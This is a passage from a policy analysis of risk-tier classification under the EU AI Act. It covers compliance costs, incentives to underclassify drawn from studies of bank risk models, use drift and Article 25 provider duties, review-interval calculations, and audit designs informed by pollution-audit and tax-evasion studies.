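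The first public dispute was over Mueller's higher estimate, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, that a typical small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. The think tank CEPS, which had carried out the cost study with two partners, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had probably added the highest set-up cost to a year of maintenance. A firm would pay that much only if it had no quality system. Commission staff left the cost of a quality system out of their impact assessment because they believed most companies making AI already had one (ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021)). That is plausible for a medical device maker, but less so for a startup selling its first recruitment tool.

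The adopted Act also gives small firms some relief, including simpler technical documentation and lower fees. However, the appliedAI Institute for Europe considers the savings uncertain, so a break-even chance calculated from any of these estimates is only a rough guide.

### What the model leaves out

A fine may be smaller than the other losses if the product has to leave the market or business customers cancel their contracts. If the €5 million firm would lose €500,000 in sales on top of the €150,000 fine, its break-even chance of detection is 33% to 49%. With the fine alone, complying would cost more even if detection were certain. Somebody harmed by the system might also sue, and the provider's failure to run required tests would probably help their case.

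Public bodies could face no fine, because each EU country decides to what extent they can be fined. A ministry that builds its own system may worry more about a court case or a newspaper story than about a fine.

The model also assumes that the provider knows the correct tier and can estimate the chance of detection. Since the high-risk rules do not apply yet, nobody has an inspection record from which to estimate that chance. Some founders may overestimate it, while others may not know that market surveillance authorities exist.

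### Banks that rate their own loans

Like an AI provider choosing a tier, a bank that assesses the risk of its own loans saves money by reporting less risk. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that they can absorb losses. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank with an approved model can estimate for itself how likely each borrower is to default. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needs for the loan.

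Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied German business loans from 2008 to 2012. Banks moved their loans, one portfolio at a time, to a system in which their own estimates of default risk affected how much capital they needed. Two banks could therefore estimate the same company's chance of default in the same year, when only one of the estimates affected a bank's capital requirement. The estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower.

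This comparison rules out the simplest innocent explanation, that the loans under the new system went to safer companies. Actual defaults also showed that the estimates were too low. Among the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, the average estimated default rate was 0.06%, but 0.53% defaulted. Behn and colleagues calculate that banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for the unsecured part of these loans if the requirement had reflected actual defaults.

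Banks with less capital, which had more to gain from underestimating risk, gave lower risk estimates for the same company. The underestimation disappeared, and even reversed, among the banks with the most capital. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests that they knew the real risk. The bias was greatest in new loans. Banks did not suddenly lower their estimates for existing borrowers, a change that a supervisor could easily have noticed.

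This need not be fraud, and Behn and colleagues avoid calling it that. The bank whose model gives a company the lowest risk estimate may offer the best terms and win its business. The loans a bank makes would then tend to be those whose risk it had underestimated, even if it never tried to. Behn and colleagues cannot exclude this explanation, but think the interest rates make it unlikely to account for the whole gap.

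American data give a similar result. *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compares the risk estimates that 15 banks reported for the same syndicated loans, which several banks fund together, between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates. The gap between banks with little capital and those with a lot was as large as one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted value, which is used to calculate its capital requirement, by about a third.

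Plosser and Santos found that the link between low capital and low risk estimates held when they compared each bank with itself as its capital changed, so lasting differences in caution between banks can't explain it. The link was stronger for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less and a bank has more room for judgement.

The two studies differ on one point, as the German bias was greatest for the safest borrowers, while the American link with capital was stronger for riskier ones. Both studies explain their results by the same formula for turning default estimates into capital, in which a small change in the estimate matters most for safe borrowers. They measured the bias differently, so the results may be compatible. Still, the use of one formula to explain both patterns is a warning that researchers can often find an incentive that fits a pattern after they have seen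 it.

Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, compared 115 banks in 21 countries before and after supervisors approved their models. After approval, the ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets fell by 0.029 from an average of 0.515. A fall of that size would raise an average bank's reported capital ratio from 10.6% to 11.2% with no new capital.

A before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than two estimates for the same borrower, because reported risk might have fallen when banks moved to safer loans, measured risk better or used faulty models. Mariathasan and Merrouche tested each possibility. When they controlled for types of loan in a much smaller sample, the average fall was no longer statistically clear, but it remained among banks with little capital. The fall was smaller in countries with stricter external audits, which honest modelling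 mistakes would not easily explain. Among banks with little capital that later failed or needed rescue, those with approved models had reported falling risk beforehand. Mariathasan and Merrouche think manipulation best explains the results, but they cannot rule out the other explanations.

Much of the disagreement between banks is probably honest. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large US banks gave widely different estimates for the same loans, but only a few banks gave consistently high or low ones. Europe Economics' *Uses and abuses of modelling adjustments*, commissioned by a banking industry association, cites an estimate that 75% of the variation in credit risk weights reflects real differences in risk. The other 25% could still include some bias.

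### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The bank studies are good evidence that self-reported risk estimates can be too low when a lower figure saves money, but their percentages do not apply to AI. A bank gains a little from every small reduction in its estimate, whereas an AI provider gains only if its description moves the system into a lower tier. Most systems that clearly belong in one tier therefore offer little opportunity to gain by understating risk.

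The banks in these studies were also large, had specialist staff and made thousands of estimates. A startup may classify one product once, without a lawyer, so it is less able than a bank to exploit the rules and more likely to misunderstand them.

Differences in supervision could make the problem worse or better for AI than it was for banks. Supervisors had to approve the banks' models in advance, while an AI provider can claim an exemption without approval. But US banks faced no specified penalty for a poor model, as Plosser and Santos point out, whereas the AI Act has fines.

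An AI provider's misclassification is also harder to detect from later outcomes than a lender's bad credit model. A loan either defaults or it doesn't, and enough defaults will expose the model's errors. But a high-risk recruitment tool may never cause a known injury, and a correctly classified minimal-risk system may still harm somebody.

### Errors that lean low without a strategy

Some of the confusion over terms such as "safety component" should produce ratings that are too high as well as ratings that are too low. But if a company settles every doubt in its own favour, unclear law will also lower its ratings, even if it sincerely believes each answer.

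Providers that don't know how customers use their product mostly underclassify it. A provider that doesn't know customers are using its general scoring tool to rank job applicants will leave that use out of its assessment. It is much less likely to invent a high-risk use.

Optimism also pushes classifications towards the lower tier. Engineers who have spent two years making a system accurate may find it hard to think of it as high-risk, even though accuracy does not change its tier. Competition could then make the problem worse, as in the banks' innocent explanation. If honest suppliers disagree about whether a tool is high-risk, those who think it is not can charge less and reach customers sooner, so underclassified products would be overrepresented on the market.

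Questionnaires can lead organisations to classify a system too low or too high. If a system becomes high-risk only when somebody answers "yes", a busy employee who answers "no" to every confusing question will underclassify it. Long questionnaires can also cause overclassification. If the correct answer to all 20 questions is "no" and each has an independent 2% chance of a mistaken "yes", about a third of minimal-risk systems will end up in the higher tier. Adding a "don't know" answer that refers the question to an expert would reduce both problems.

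### Reasons to choose a higher tier

The potential fines give large companies a reason to be cautious. If a company would pay €319,000 to comply and faces a maximum fine of at least €15 million, compliance breaks even at about a 2% chance of detection. A large company may pay more to comply than a small firm, but it also has more to lose. The person deciding may be even more cautious, since a lawyer is more likely to get into trouble for an illegal product than for unnecessary paperwork.

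A company may also want the higher tier for commercial reasons. A hospital or bank might prefer a supplier that already meets the high-risk requirements, and certification can be a selling point against a cheaper rival. The higher tier is most attractive to a company that already has a quality system. Such a company does not need to misclassify its product, though, because it can meet the requirements voluntarily and still record the correct tier.

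Some firms avoid the costs lawfully. Several people told the European Commission's researchers that they might decide not to make regulated AI. Other firms could remove a ranking function so that their product really falls in the lower tier. An auditor should not count either decision as underclassification.

### How to tell strategy from honest error

Random errors go in both directions, but strategic errors should lean towards the lower tier. Error counts can hide this difference, which is another reason to report the two error rates separately. If 20 of 100 systems are high-risk, and people misclassify 10% of those and 10% of the other 80, they will underclassify two systems and overclassify eight, even though the error rates are equal.

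A lean towards the lower tier is still not enough to show strategy, since optimism and ignorance can produce it too. The explanations differ in what should make errors more common:

| Explanation | Likely direction | What should increase the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear law | Both | Disputed terms, whatever the higher tier costs |
| Ignorance of the use | Mostly too low | Products with many uses the provider cannot see |
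| Optimism | Too low | Personal involvement in the product, even if the higher tier is free |
| Legal caution | Too high | Large penalties and cheap compliance |
| Strategy | Too low | A costly higher tier and weak inspection |

Strategic errors should therefore become more common as the higher tier gets more expensive. Researchers could test this by following the same firms as their costs change, for example when the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. They would have to allow for the new guidance and advice that firms will receive around the same time. Comparing small firms with large ones is a poor test because small firms also tend to know less about the law.

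Strategic errors should also cluster just below the threshold for a higher tier. Where a questionnaire produces a score, as in Canada, an auditor can look for an unusual number of systems a point or two below the next level. The AI Act has no score, but an auditor could look for many files that describe different products in wording close to that of an exemption. Since firms can also redesign their products to stay below the threshold, the auditor has to test what the products do. A tool that only reformats CVs, for example, is correctly classified in the lower tier even if its description closely matches an exemption.

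Sales materials are roughly comparable to the interest rates in the German study, because a provider whose brochure contradicts its file probably knows that the file is incomplete. A single contradiction could arise because two departments failed to communicate. An honest mistake becomes less plausible if most of a company's contradictions make its products look less risky to the authority.

How firms respond to stricter inspection is less clear evidence of cheating for AI than for banks. If firms move their AI systems to higher risk tiers after an authority announces inspections, they may have stopped cheating, or they may have read the rules properly for the first time.

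Researchers could build on the German design with a more direct experiment, asking staff to classify their company's systems confidentially and without consequences, then comparing the answers with the official files. Staff who misunderstand the law should make the same mistakes in both. If the official tiers are lower than the confidential ones mainly where the higher tier would cost the company more, strategy is the more likely explanation. The same people should give both answers under the same version of the law, because a lawyer who corrects an engineer's honest mistake would also create a difference.

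## When use becomes riskier after classification

A provider can classify a system correctly and the tier can still be wrong a year later because people have started using the system differently, which is called use drift. New software and new law can also make an old classification wrong. A reviewer therefore has five changes to look for: a new purpose, new users or affected people, more reliance on the output, a changed model or added function, and a changed rule.

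### One summariser, five changes

Suppose a benefits agency buys a tool that summarises long documents. The supplier sells it for general office work and tells customers in all its materials not to use it for decisions about people's benefits. The agency's policy department uses it to condense research reports. Annex III does not list that use, so the tool is not high-risk.

A few months later, officers who handle wage subsidies for employers try the tool on application files. This purpose is much closer to a decision, but the tier stays the same because the applicants are companies and the relevant entry in Annex III covers only natural persons. Then colleagues who handle disability benefits ask for access. They do the same task, but their files are about people, and Annex III lists evaluating people's eligibility for public benefits. From then on, the tool can stay out of the high-risk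 tier only if it meets an exemption condition.

The agency's classification seems defensible at first, because officers use the summary as a guide to the file and read the medical reports themselves. As the backlog grows, some officers stop opening the reports. The software is the same, but a fact that the summary leaves out can no longer affect those officers' decisions. *Update Opacity* (2026) counts a move from decision support to automated decisions as a change of intended purpose. But the agency's officers still click "approve" on every claim, so the change doesn't appear in any record.

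Next, the supplier adds a button that sorts documents by how well they match a description, and officers use it to rank claims by apparent merit. The tool now evaluates individual claimants, which is profiling, so no exemption can apply.

A system's tier could also change because the rules change, even if people use it as before. The European Commission reviews the Annex III list every year and can add, amend or remove uses, or change the exemption conditions. One change of law can affect many products at once. For example, the new EU device rules moved most of the class I software in RIVM's comparison to a higher class.

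If the agency reconsidered the tier only when it installed an update, it would notice the ranking button but miss the other four changes.

### When the deployer becomes the provider

Article 25 of the AI Act sets out when a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party takes on a provider's obligations. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this happens when the organisation does one of three things:

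- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of a system that nobody has classified as high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

The benefits agency's case involves a change of purpose, which is the kind of change that moves a system up a tier. "Substantial modification" concerns systems that are already high-risk, so a reviewer who looked only for substantial modifications could wrongly conclude that the summariser needed no new classification.

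As the new provider, the agency would need technical documentation for a product it did not build. The original provider normally has to help. Since the July 2026 amendment, Article 25 specifies that this help includes sharing technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The amendment, published on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, also allows fines for breaching this duty.

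However, the duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, as the summariser's supplier did. The agency could therefore have all of a provider's obligations without the documents it needs to meet them. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out that a separate duty on suppliers of components has no such exception, so it is unclear whether the supplier would still owe some help. The safest course for the agency would be to stop using the tool on claims until the supplier agreed to cooperate.

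If the supplier had instead advertised the tool for any office task without excluding high-risk uses, the draft guidelines would count those uses as part of its intended purpose from the start. The supplier would then have underclassified its product, and the agency would not have changed the purpose. A reviewer should read the sales materials from the time of purchase before deciding who made the mistake.

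Gradual change is the hardest case to judge under Article 25. The phrase "modify the intended purpose" suggests a deliberate act, but officers who paste claims into a text box have not announced a new purpose. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant. The personnel department still ranks job applicants by hand, but some employees use the assistant to summarise CVs and others ask it for systematic comparisons of candidates. Schnurr thinks it is unclear whether the company has become the provider of a high-risk system, and warns that a low threshold would turn a great many deployers into providers.

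That warning is more convincing for summaries than for comparisons. If a company could avoid a provider's duties because no manager approved the comparisons, it would have a reason not to find out what its staff do. A sensible rule would be that an organisation adopts a purpose once a manager knows about the practice and lets it continue. The Act does not contain this rule, and a court might choose a different one. Schnurr's paper is part of a project by the think tank CERRE that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Companies that sell general-purpose tools have an interest in how this question is answered, though CERRE attributes the views to Schnurr alone.

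The European Commission was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 in May 2026. Article 25 is also among the postponed rules, so organisations have time to find out how their staff use these tools before they could be in breach of it.

### Substantial changes to a system that is already high-risk

A change to a high-risk system is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The system then needs a new conformity assessment, even if only its current deployer will keep using it (Mishcon's *Article 43*). *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes providers having to wait for new certificates. Most providers of Annex III systems would wait less because they can assess their own compliance, but they would still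 have to carry out the new assessment.

The Act is slightly inconsistent about the threshold. Under the definition, a change has to affect compliance. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page has a lower standard, under which it is enough that a change "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system as an example. The definition should prevail, since recitals only help to interpret the law. But a provider cannot know whether a new operating system affects accuracy or security until someone tests it, so in practice it has to investigate any change that might.

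Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a high-risk tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's personnel department later uses the tool to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. Together these changes probably amount to a substantial modification. If the video feature inferred emotions, the retailer would also have to check whether the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces applies.

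Smaller changes are harder to judge. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it every year on the last 12 months of applications, or lower the score needed to reach the shortlist. The vendor might replace the underlying language model. Schnurr doesn't give a definite answer for these cases, because much depends on what the provider anticipated in the first assessment. A provider can therefore reduce later work by writing a broad assessment. This seems reasonable if the provider tested the tool on the wider range of jobs or with the new model. An auditor would learn very little from a long list of "foreseen" changes without any tests.

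*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) warns that a deployer might choose one technique over another to stay below the threshold. The deployer could steer a model with prompts instead of fine-tuning it (training it further), and argue that this hadn't changed the system much, even if the effect was the same. The argument looks weak, because the definition depends on the effect of the change and doesn't mention the technique. Schnurr lists revised system prompts among the changes that may alter a system's risks, but an organisation that records only new model versions could easily overlook them.

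When a system keeps learning, changes in its behaviour are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) considers unplanned drift the hardest case for AI agents, whose behaviour can change while they run. It argues that measuring a substantial modification requires first defining which parts of the agent's running state belong to the system.

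Not knowing exactly when a system changed is a problem for judging compliance, but it may be less serious for choosing a tier. If an agent that used to schedule officers' appointments starts sorting benefit claims, a log of its actions would show the new task even if nobody could date the change. Deciding who is responsible is harder. Schnurr notes that Article 25 does not suit an agent that moves into a high-risk area by itself, because it was written on the assumption that somebody chose the new purpose.

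The test can also miss changes that matter only in combination. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate a patient's risk before surgery and another to monitor patients on the ward afterwards. The second system uses the first one's estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms. If the first system's provider recalibrates its model under a plan it declared in advance, the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarms may then work less well, even though the alarm system itself hasn't changed.

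Many small updates can have a similar effect. Suppose each of five updates makes a recruitment tool one percentage point less accurate for older applicants. A provider that compares each version only with the previous one might call every change routine. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office could consider requiring providers to check periodically whether small updates add up to a substantial modification, but wants the Office to weigh the extra burden. The check seems worthwhile if the provider compares the current version with the one it originally assessed.

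None of this helps much with a system that was never high-risk, because it has no initial conformity assessment to use as a baseline. For the summariser, the best substitute is a dated classification note that lists its purpose, the departments that use it, the people it affects and what officers do with its output.

### Changes to medical devices

US device law focuses on changes the manufacturer makes. The manufacturer of an FDA-cleared device must seek new clearance if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it makes a major change to the intended use. Because AI models may need frequent updates, the FDA can also authorise a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results it will accept. It can then make those changes without new clearance. These plans are for improving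 a device within its intended use, so the FDA cannot use them to approve a new purpose in advance.

Schnurr recommends the MDCG's guidance on software changes as a model for the EU AI Act because it combines a flowchart with examples of significant and non-significant changes. The guidance helps manufacturers of devices still sold under the old directives decide whether a change ends their right to rely on those directives. If it does, the manufacturer still has to use Rule 11 to find the device's new class.

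Both systems can miss a change that happens entirely inside a hospital. Suppose the FDA cleared software for finding fractures in adults' X-rays, and doctors start using it on children. US law generally lets doctors use a device outside its labelling, which is called off-label use. The manufacturer has changed nothing, so it has no reason to seek a new clearance, and it may not hear about the practice until the software misses a child's fracture.

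### Reviewing a DPIA

Article 35(11) of the GDPR covers more of these situations. It requires the controller, where necessary, to review whether its processing still matches the DPIA, at least when the risk changes. This applies even if the software has not been updated. If the benefits agency did a DPIA for summarising disability claims, it should review that assessment when officers stop reading the medical reports, because an incomplete summary is then more likely to lead to somebody losing their benefit.

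The duty also falls on the organisation best placed to see the change. The summariser's supplier may not know how officers read a file, but the officers' team leader can ask them.

The weakness of reviewing a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) when the risk changes is that somebody has to notice the change. If an agency originally decided that it didn't need a DPIA, it has no assessment to review. It would have to repeat the screening, which it is unlikely to do if staff have forgotten the original decision. Organisations should therefore set a review date for decisions not to do a DPIA, as well as for finished DPIAs.

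### How often does a tier go out of date?

Nobody can yet know how often AI systems move between official risk tiers under the AI Act, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet and researchers have no group of registered systems to follow over time. Several other kinds of data describe what happens to AI after release, but they do not measure these moves.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices cleared by the FDA with the agency's recall database in November 2024 and found that 60 of them (6.3%) had 182 recalls in total. Recalls do not measure how often use becomes riskier after classification, though they are the easiest data to mistake for such a measure.

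A recall usually means that something is wrong with the product. Of the 182 recalls that Lee and colleagues counted, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors. The four types of fault for which they give figures add up to 180, which leaves only two recalls for the remaining category, changes after marketing. A device can be recalled without changing class, and it may never be recalled even if doctors use it for a riskier purpose. The study also left out software updates that the manufacturer did not label as recalls.

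First recalls were most common soon after clearance. About 3.4% of devices had one within a year, another 3.1% in the next two years and another 1.7% in the two years after that. Devices without reported clinical validation also had higher odds of a recall. Both findings suggest that many of the faults were there from the beginning rather than developing through gradual drift. Problems from use drift might instead become more common later, since staff need time to find new uses for a tool and to start trusting it.

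A study of off-label use would be closer to the question, because it would count uses outside the stated purpose. But an off-label use need not belong in a higher tier. Using the fracture software on a 17-year-old instead of an adult, for example, might not change its class. Calculating a rate of drift also requires counting classified systems, but such a study might count patients or scans, and thousands of off-label scans could come from a single popular device.

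Surveys of chatbot users also don't measure how many systems are in the wrong tier. If a survey found that 30% of people who use a general-purpose chatbot ask it for health advice or treat it as a companion, those people might be using perhaps a handful of products, and they might have asked about their health since launch day. The finding would be evidence to a provider that a use is foreseeable, but the tier would still depend on the purpose the provider states and promotes.

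The US federal inventories come closest to measuring how often this happens, because they record tiers for the same uses in different years. In Brookings' comparison, eight of the 800 or so lower-tier uses, roughly 1%, moved up within a year. But the rules changed between the two inventories, and an inventory records a new tier only if an agency notices the change and reports it, as Homeland Security did in the middle of 2026. The true rate could be much higher, because the 1% would not include a case where officers started relying on a summary and nobody reported it.

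### Choosing a review interval without knowing the rate

An organisation can still plan its reviews by assuming a rate and checking how much the answer depends on it. Suppose all its classifications are correct at the start and 5% of those that are still correct go out of date each year. After three years, 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, are still correct, so about 14% are out of date. In general, if d is the yearly rate and t the number of years, then

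share out of date = 1 − (1 − d)^t

To keep this share at or below a limit L, the organisation has to review its systems before (1 − d)^t falls below 1 − L. Taking logarithms gives the longest interval it can allow:

T = ln(1 − L) / ln(1 − d)

At 5% a year and a limit of 10%, T is about two years. The table gives other combinations, rounded down.

| Assumed yearly rate | Out of date after three years | Interval for a 10% limit | Interval for a 5% limit | Interval for a 2% limit |
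|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 5.2 years | 2.5 years | 1 year |
| 5% | 14% | 2 years | 1 year | 4 months |
| 10% | 27% | 1 year | 5 months | 2 months |
| 20% | 49% | 5 months | 2 months | 1 month |

Under the Council's draft, DPIAs would be reviewed every three years. Whether that is often enough depends on how quickly assessments go out of date. At 2% a year, only 6% would be out of date by the review, but at 20% a year almost half would be.

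The limit in the table applies just before a review, when the share of out-of-date classifications is highest. If the organisation spreads its reviews evenly over time, some classifications will be new while others are nearly due for review. If 5% go out of date each year and each is reviewed every three years, about 7% would be out of date at any time, instead of 14% at the end of each cycle. An organisation that cares about the average could therefore wait about twice as long between reviews.

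The formula also assumes that reviewers find every outdated classification. If they find only 60%, the rest carry over to the next cycle. With a yearly review and a 5% rate, the share of outdated classifications just before each review would eventually settle at about 8% rather than 5%. To get back to 5%, the organisation would have to review its systems roughly every seven months or improve its reviews.

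A single rate for all systems is probably the least realistic assumption. Suppose an organisation has 200 lower-tier systems. Fifty are general-purpose assistants, whose classifications go out of date at 17% a year, and 150 are specialised tools, such as spelling checkers, with a rate of 1%. The average is 5%, so about ten classifications will be out of date after a year, eight or nine of them for assistants. By reviewing only the assistants, the organisation would find about 85% of the outdated classifications with a quarter of the work.

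To replace the assumed rate with a measured one, the organisation could take 60 systems that it correctly classified a year ago and classify them again. If three now belong in a different tier, the best estimate is 5% a year, but with so few systems the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%. For a 5% limit, the interval could be five years if the rate is 1%, but only four months if it is 14%. The organisation could sensibly start with a short interval and lengthen it as more results come in.

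A new rule can make many classifications wrong on the same day, so regular reviews are not enough, whatever the interval between them. An organisation should check every affected system when the law changes, even if it finished its last review a week earlier.

### Signs that a system's use has changed

Between reviews, an organisation can watch for signs that a system needs its next review early. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that the tier is wrong.

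| Sign | What may have changed | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Logs show one department uploading far more files | The purpose | A busy month |
| A new department asks for accounts | The users or the people affected | It does the same work as the old users |
| The contract adds a feature or a connection to the case database | The software's function | Nobody uses the new feature |
| People complain about scores or unexplained delays | How staff use the output | The complaint is about another system |
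| Staff almost never override the output | How much they rely on it | The output has become more accurate |

Override rates are particularly easy to misread. If the benefits officers rejected 12% of the tool's rankings in January and 1% in June, the tool may have improved or the officers may have stopped checking. The agency could look at how long the officers spend on each file and how often they open the medical reports. It could also ask an experienced officer to decide a sample of claims without seeing the ranking. If that officer disagrees with far more than 1% of the rankings, the other officers are probably accepting them without much thought.

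Many lower-tier systems may not have useful logs, because the AI Act requires automatic logging only for high-risk systems, so the benefits agency should ask for logs when it buys the summariser. But reading everything employees type into an assistant is systematic monitoring, which could require a data protection impact assessment. Counting uploads by department is less intrusive and would still have shown when the disability team started using the tool.

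It also helps to record changes as they happen. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) proposes questions for providers preparing their technical documentation, including how they define a relevant change and whether they log its date, the person responsible and the justification. Those questions cover the provider's changes, but a deployer could keep the same kind of log for its own changes, such as a new prompt, a new group of users or permission to skip a check.

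The same list includes a question about how the provider's monitoring plan detects data drift, a change in the data a system receives. That is different from use drift. If the benefits agency checks only whether the summaries are still accurate, it could get excellent results every month while officers use the summaries for a purpose nobody has classified.

The Commission has to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, and it could include a question about who uses the system and for what. But these plans are compulsory only for high-risk systems. The summariser would not have one when its use started to change, so the agency would have to choose voluntarily to make somebody responsible for monitoring how it is used.

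## Which audit designs find wrong tiers

The benefits agency's original note on its summariser was correct, so an auditor could find the error only by looking at how officers use the tool now. How many wrong tiers an audit finds depends on what evidence the auditor examines, how they select systems, and when they carry out the audit.

| Design | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that paperwork exists | Missing assessments and registrations | A wrong tier with a complete file |
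| Reclassifying from the organisation's description | Rules that the organisation misread | Functions and uses that the description leaves out |
| Reclassifying from evidence of actual use | Incomplete descriptions and use drift | Systems that are on no list |
| Searching for undeclared systems | Systems that nobody assessed, or that somebody wrongly considered out of scope | The correct tier, which takes a further review |
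| Random selection | The share of tiers that are wrong | Rare errors, unless the sample is large |
| Targeted selection | More errors per file, if the warning signs are good | The overall error rate, and errors without a warning sign |
| One-off review | Errors that exist on that day | Later changes |
| Review triggered by a change | Errors that follow a recorded change | Changes that nobody records |

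Suppose a company's file says that a recruitment tool only reformats CVs, but the tool also ranks applicants. An auditor who only checks that the paperwork is complete will miss the mistake. An auditor who reclassifies the tool from the file will agree that it is exempt, because the description doesn't mention ranking. An auditor who loads 20 test CVs and gets them back in order of merit will find the mistake in an afternoon. But if the company never listed the tool, someone would first have to find it in purchase records, supplier contracts or the list of applications that staff log in to.

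An authority can combine these designs, for example by checking the paperwork of every system and testing only a few. To learn how common errors are, it needs to select some cases at random. If inspectors visit only companies that attracted complaints and find errors at half of them, they have learned little about the rest.

Experiments that compare audit designs for AI tiers do not seem to exist. The best evidence comes from pollution and tax.

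### Auditors chosen and paid by the firms they audit

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory normally hires and pays its own auditor, who measures the factory's emissions and reports them to the regulator. The system has safeguards on paper. Auditors need a new certificate every two years, can audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and can lose their certificate for inaccurate reports.

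Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. Of the 473 factories in their sample, 240 kept the old system. The other 233, which the researchers chose at random, got a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee that covered the cost of the work.
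- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The readings for particulate matter, a type of air pollution, were especially suspicious. Auditors reported 93% of factories as within the limit, but 59% of the back-checks were above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. An auditor inventing a reading would have good reason to choose one in that range, because it would pass without looking implausibly low.

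The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the factories with the new one, so the result isn't just due to better auditors joining the experiment. Average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much the readings vary), mostly because of cuts at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties.

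The researchers introduced the four parts together, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Even with back-checks, an auditor known for leniency attracts business if factories can still choose their auditor. An assigned auditor can take a bribe on top of the fee if nobody checks the readings. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped separately.

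The same conflict of interest arises when reviewers check risk tiers. A manufacturer of medical software pays the notified body that reviews it, and a company that hires a consultant to confirm its AI Act tier also pays the reviewer and hopes for a favourable opinion. An authority could instead assign reviewers at random, pay them from a common fund and have someone else repeat a fifth of their classifications without seeing the first answer.

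The accuracy bonus is harder to copy because a second lawyer's classification is an opinion, not a physical measurement like an engineer's repeat pollution reading ten days later. A bonus for matching that opinion could teach reviewers to guess what the second lawyer will think. It would be safer to pay the bonus only for getting facts right, such as whether the software produces a ranking.

The experiment also did little about factories that submitted no audit. In the first year, 30% of those under the new system and 26% of those under the old one submitted none. Some had closed or changed their products, some disputed that the rule applied to them, and others took the risk. Better auditors would also miss AI systems that were never registered.

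Factories also knew the dates of their regular audits and could have run their pollution controls harder on those days. Similarly, a provider that knows when an auditor is coming could switch off a ranking function. It is harder to prepare for an unannounced test or a review of logs from the months before the visit.

### Income that nobody else reports

Danish tax data show which self-reported facts most need an audit. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and deliberately did not audit the rest.

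The evasion rate was 0.3% for income that a third party such as an employer had also reported to the authority, and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. About 95% of all income was of the kind that third parties report, so the overall rate was only about 2%, and nearly nine-tenths of the missing money was in the remaining 5%. Kleven and colleagues attribute the low overall rate to most Danish taxpayers having little opportunity to cheat. Seen alone, that rate could hide how much evasion there is in income that only the taxpayer reports.

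A provider's description of its own AI system is self-reported, but outsiders often hold records of what the system is for. If a hospital's tender asks for software to prioritise emergency patients, and the winning supplier's file describes "administrative support", an auditor can compare the two documents. Auditors can also check the provider's description against customer contracts, user manuals and a deployer's data protection impact assessment. They should spend more time on claims that no such record can confirm, such as a claim that officials barely look at a system's score.

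The comparison with tax is limited. A computer can check the amount an employer reports against the tax return, but when an auditor learns the software's purpose from a hospital's tender, somebody still has to apply the law to it. The 37% is also a share of income, not of people, and can't be used to estimate how many providers choose the wrong tier.

Kleven and colleagues also sent some taxpayers a letter warning of a possible audit. Both the letters and past audits raised self-reported income, and letters that gave a higher chance of an audit had a larger effect. A market surveillance authority could try such letters on providers that claim the Article 6(3) exemption. It would have to carry out the audits too, or providers would soon stop believing the letters.

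### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. In practice the law has two tiers, covered and not covered, and employers decide which one applies to them.

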